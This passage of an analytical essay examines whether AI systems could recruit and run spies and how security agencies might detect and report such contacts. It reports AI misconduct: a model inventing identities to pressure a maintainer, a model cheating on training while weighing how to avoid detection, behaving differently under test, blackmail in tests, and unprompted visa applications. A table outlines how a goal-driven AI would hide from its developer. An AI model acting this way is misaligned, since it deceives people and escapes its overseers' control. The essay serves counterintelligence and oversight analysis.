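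Within eight days, Wei concluded that his correspondent was asking him to commit espionage, but he worked for him anyway. Doubting the man's story did not protect Wei, because he could accept the man's friendship and money without believing it.

### What a handler cannot supply by writing

States backed the known handlers. The KGB could leave $50,000 under a footbridge, and when Ames was in danger it spread false explanations for the CIA's losses. SCSP lists what Western services believe they owe an agent, including training, payment, asylum and, if the agent is about to be exposed, a way out for the agent's family. An AI can make these promises in writing, but someone else has to keep them. Hanssen mocked even the Russians for telling him about savings he could never collect.

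Protection may matter less to agents who are cheap to recruit and easy to replace. Nothing public suggests that Schultz's or Wei's handlers ever planned to get them out of the United States, yet both men kept working for them. An AI could therefore come closest to replacing a human handler where the service cares least about losing the agent.

An AI handler would also have difficulty with meetings, which help a handler judge the agent. Mulligan warns that agents can now use AI to invent plausible reports and forge photographs to support them. A handler that sees only text and files could pay for these for a long time. But Mulligan also expects meetings to become more dangerous, because AI can search camera records years later. Services may come to prefer remote contact even as it becomes less reliable.

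Some agents also had a cause. Montes formed her opinions from her own reading and her classmates, and Cuba gave her a real government to help. She travelled there, and the Myerses spent an evening with Castro. An AI could discuss Nicaragua fluently or pose as a representative of a movement, but an agent who asked to visit would need somewhere to go. Mulligan notes a newer source of conviction in the unease many people who work on AI feel about its dangers. He suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure careful development, but they would still be helping a state.

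The AI's records may be the worst problem for a service. SCSP wants the system to log every message, with a short note on why the AI sent it, so that inspectors can check its conduct. SCSP says the worst outcome would be an adversary breaking in to see whom the AI is talking to, or to manipulate it. A single log could expose hundreds of people, where the KGB's file on Hanssen exposed one. Deleting the log would protect them, but the system would lose the history it needs to continue a long relationship.

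### An AI with a goal of its own

Most of these difficulties are smaller for an AI working for an intelligence service, because the service supplies what the AI lacks. An AI pursuing a goal its developers did not intend would not have that help.

| What the agent needs | AI used by a service | AI pursuing its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to write to | The AI, with an officer who can take over | The AI, for as long as it keeps running and has a record of the conversation |
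| Money | The service's budget | Whatever the AI can obtain without its operators noticing |
| Protection | Officers, embassies and asylum | None, unless people help it |
| A reason to trust the other side | A real government, even behind a false name | An invented organisation, or an open admission that it is an AI |
| Secrecy | The service guards its own records | The AI must also hide from its developer |

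An AI handler would have to conceal what it is or find people willing to help it knowingly. Concealment would amount to a false flag with no country behind it. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 tried something similar when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

The developer of an AI handler could also examine it. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that investigators can pause, copy and test an AI in ways that are impossible with a human officer. Anthropic has a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. When the model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. The case is evidence that a model may try to hide something and that inspectors can sometimes find out.

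Training can reduce some kinds of misconduct. Graves cites Anthropic's report in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people at a rate "near zero" in its tests. She thinks the more serious problem is institutional, because an agency must still find out whether a trusted system is doing its job. She also reports that results from Anthropic's tool suggested some models believed they were being tested more often than their written answers indicated. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a low rate in tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

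AI systems have also contacted government offices without anyone intending it. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a State Department official said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August 2026 and one in May. Officials processed none of them. Filling in a form is much easier than winning someone's loyalty, but the model did approach a government on its own.

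An AI that admitted what it was would need people with their own reasons to help. Participants in Kirk's trial knew they were talking to a machine and many were still sad to part from it, though nobody asked them to risk anything. The closest human parallel may be Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents to friends on the chat service Discord. No state asked him to, so a person's standing in a group can be reason enough to share secrets. OODA Loop's *Chatbot Honeypot* (2023) warned after his arrest that such chats were beginning to include AI participants. But Teixeira's friends were people, and it is unknown whether he would have done the same for a chatbot.

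### Secrets and weapons

All this evidence concerns people who passed on information, so we can infer little from it about whether a handler, human or AI, could persuade someone with a clearance to misuse a weapon or disable a defence system.

Copying a document leaves the original in place, so a spy can do it for years, and Project Slammer's subjects told themselves that it had no victim. Using a weapon can kill people at once, cannot be undone and would probably end the agent's career the same day. Kuo's method, in which each request resembles the previous one, would be hard to use to persuade someone to launch a missile, because there is no small, harmless version of a launch. A handler also usually works on one person, and a missile crew has more than one member.

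People who volunteer to sell secrets may also differ from people who would commit violence. Cooke's case cannot show whether they do, because nobody is known to have asked him for anything beyond information.

The two main forecasts also leave the question open. Mulligan's article covers only the collection of secrets and sets aside covert action, where he calls the consequences of AI "profound". SCSP treats a request for physical action as a higher-risk step that a human should approve. It reports one precedent, in which Iranian operatives used fake online identities to draw Israelis into gathering information on officials and planning sabotage. SCSP does not say that anyone carried out the sabotage, or that the Israelis they targeted had access to weapons. The plots show that online handlers sometimes ask for more than information, but not how often people agree.

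### Reporting rules and AI contacts

The main American rule on what cleared people must report is *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence put into effect in June 2017. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* still directs the commission's staff to it.

The directive's rules on contacts cover people and organisations. Cleared people must report contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, continuing ties of affection or obligation with known foreign nationals, and any contact with a foreign national that involves exchanging personal information. Relationships that exist only online count too. But the directive defines a foreign national as a person, so a companion chatbot does not count as one.

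The cases are harder if the AI pretends to be human. If it posed as a consultant in Hong Kong, the employee would believe he knew a foreigner and should report the contact, even though the consultant did not exist. If it posed as an American, he would have no foreign contact to report unless he became suspicious.

A separate ODNI rule requires employees to report any attempt to obtain classified information, or other information that the law specifically protects, by elicitation, blackmail or enticement. The rule applies "regardless of means", which plainly includes attempts by an AI. But it applies late in a recruitment. Schultz's first task was an essay on lessons from Ukraine, and an employee who waited for a request for secrets would already be taking the handler's money and might consider the handler a friend.

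Officials could require people to report every AI companion, but that might produce a flood of harmless reports. A ClearanceJobs writer already fears that reports of ordinary foreign contacts will bury the few that matter. A rule based on what the other party wants would work better. An employee would report any stranger who offered money for papers about his work or asked him to keep their dealings secret, without having to decide whether the stranger was a person.

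In ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026), the clearance lawyer John Berry writes that questions about AI use already come up in clearance cases at intelligence agencies. He says that using a companion app is not disqualifying in itself, but that heavy reliance on one could raise concerns about a person's judgement or susceptibility to manipulation. He adds that agencies differ on which tools they allow and that many employees do not know the current rules. An employee who is unsure whether an app is allowed may hesitate to report something odd that happened on it.

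### Checks after clearance

Continuous vetting would not detect an AI handler directly, because a private conversation creates no arrest record or unpaid debt. Payments might still expose the recruit. ODNI requires people with Top Secret access to report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, but Schultz's largest listed payment was about $5,500. A handler who paid in small amounts would stay below the reporting threshold, whether or not an AI wrote the messages.

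Checks on what employees do with documents are more promising, since they do not depend on who the handler is. An agency that noticed an analyst copying manuals unrelated to his job could question him without knowing who had asked for them. Such checks would still miss someone as careful as Montes.

Agencies also need to check their own AI systems. The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "co-workers", which would already have access to secrets and the trust of cleared staff. Graves proposes that counterintelligence officers track which data each system has used and which reports it has influenced, and that agencies recheck systems periodically, as they do people. She mainly worries that an AI might distort analysis, but the same records would help show whether a system had been pressing an employee for something outside its task.

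AI developers can see conversations that no security office can. UA.News reported that in October 2026 a White House working group told AI companies that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty. The report did not specify how officials would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report. The arrangement would not cover a foreign service running a model on its own computers.

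### A safer way to come forward

DCSA's *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* tells cleared employees to take problems to their own agency's security office, whose procedures may vary. This is adequate for someone who has received one strange message but much less inviting to someone who has already taken money. ODNI warns that people who fail to report can lose their clearance, and the directive contains no assurance for those who report late.

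Charney's proposed office would serve spies who are already deeply involved. A more limited scheme could cover people at an earlier stage, such as Schultz after his first essay, when he had taken $200 for something lawful. The government would give up little by being lenient at that point, and critics could hardly object that the scheme let people get rich by selling secrets first. Wei might have used such a scheme in his second week, when he told a friend, rather than an investigator, about his suspicions.

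Early reports would be more useful against an AI that was writing to hundreds of people. One person's messages would give investigators accounts, phrases and payment routes to look for elsewhere. Officials could then warn other likely targets that their correspondent might be an AI. Most volunteers in Gressel's study picked out the AI after a similar warning, although they were choosing between two partners, which is easier than judging a single stranger.
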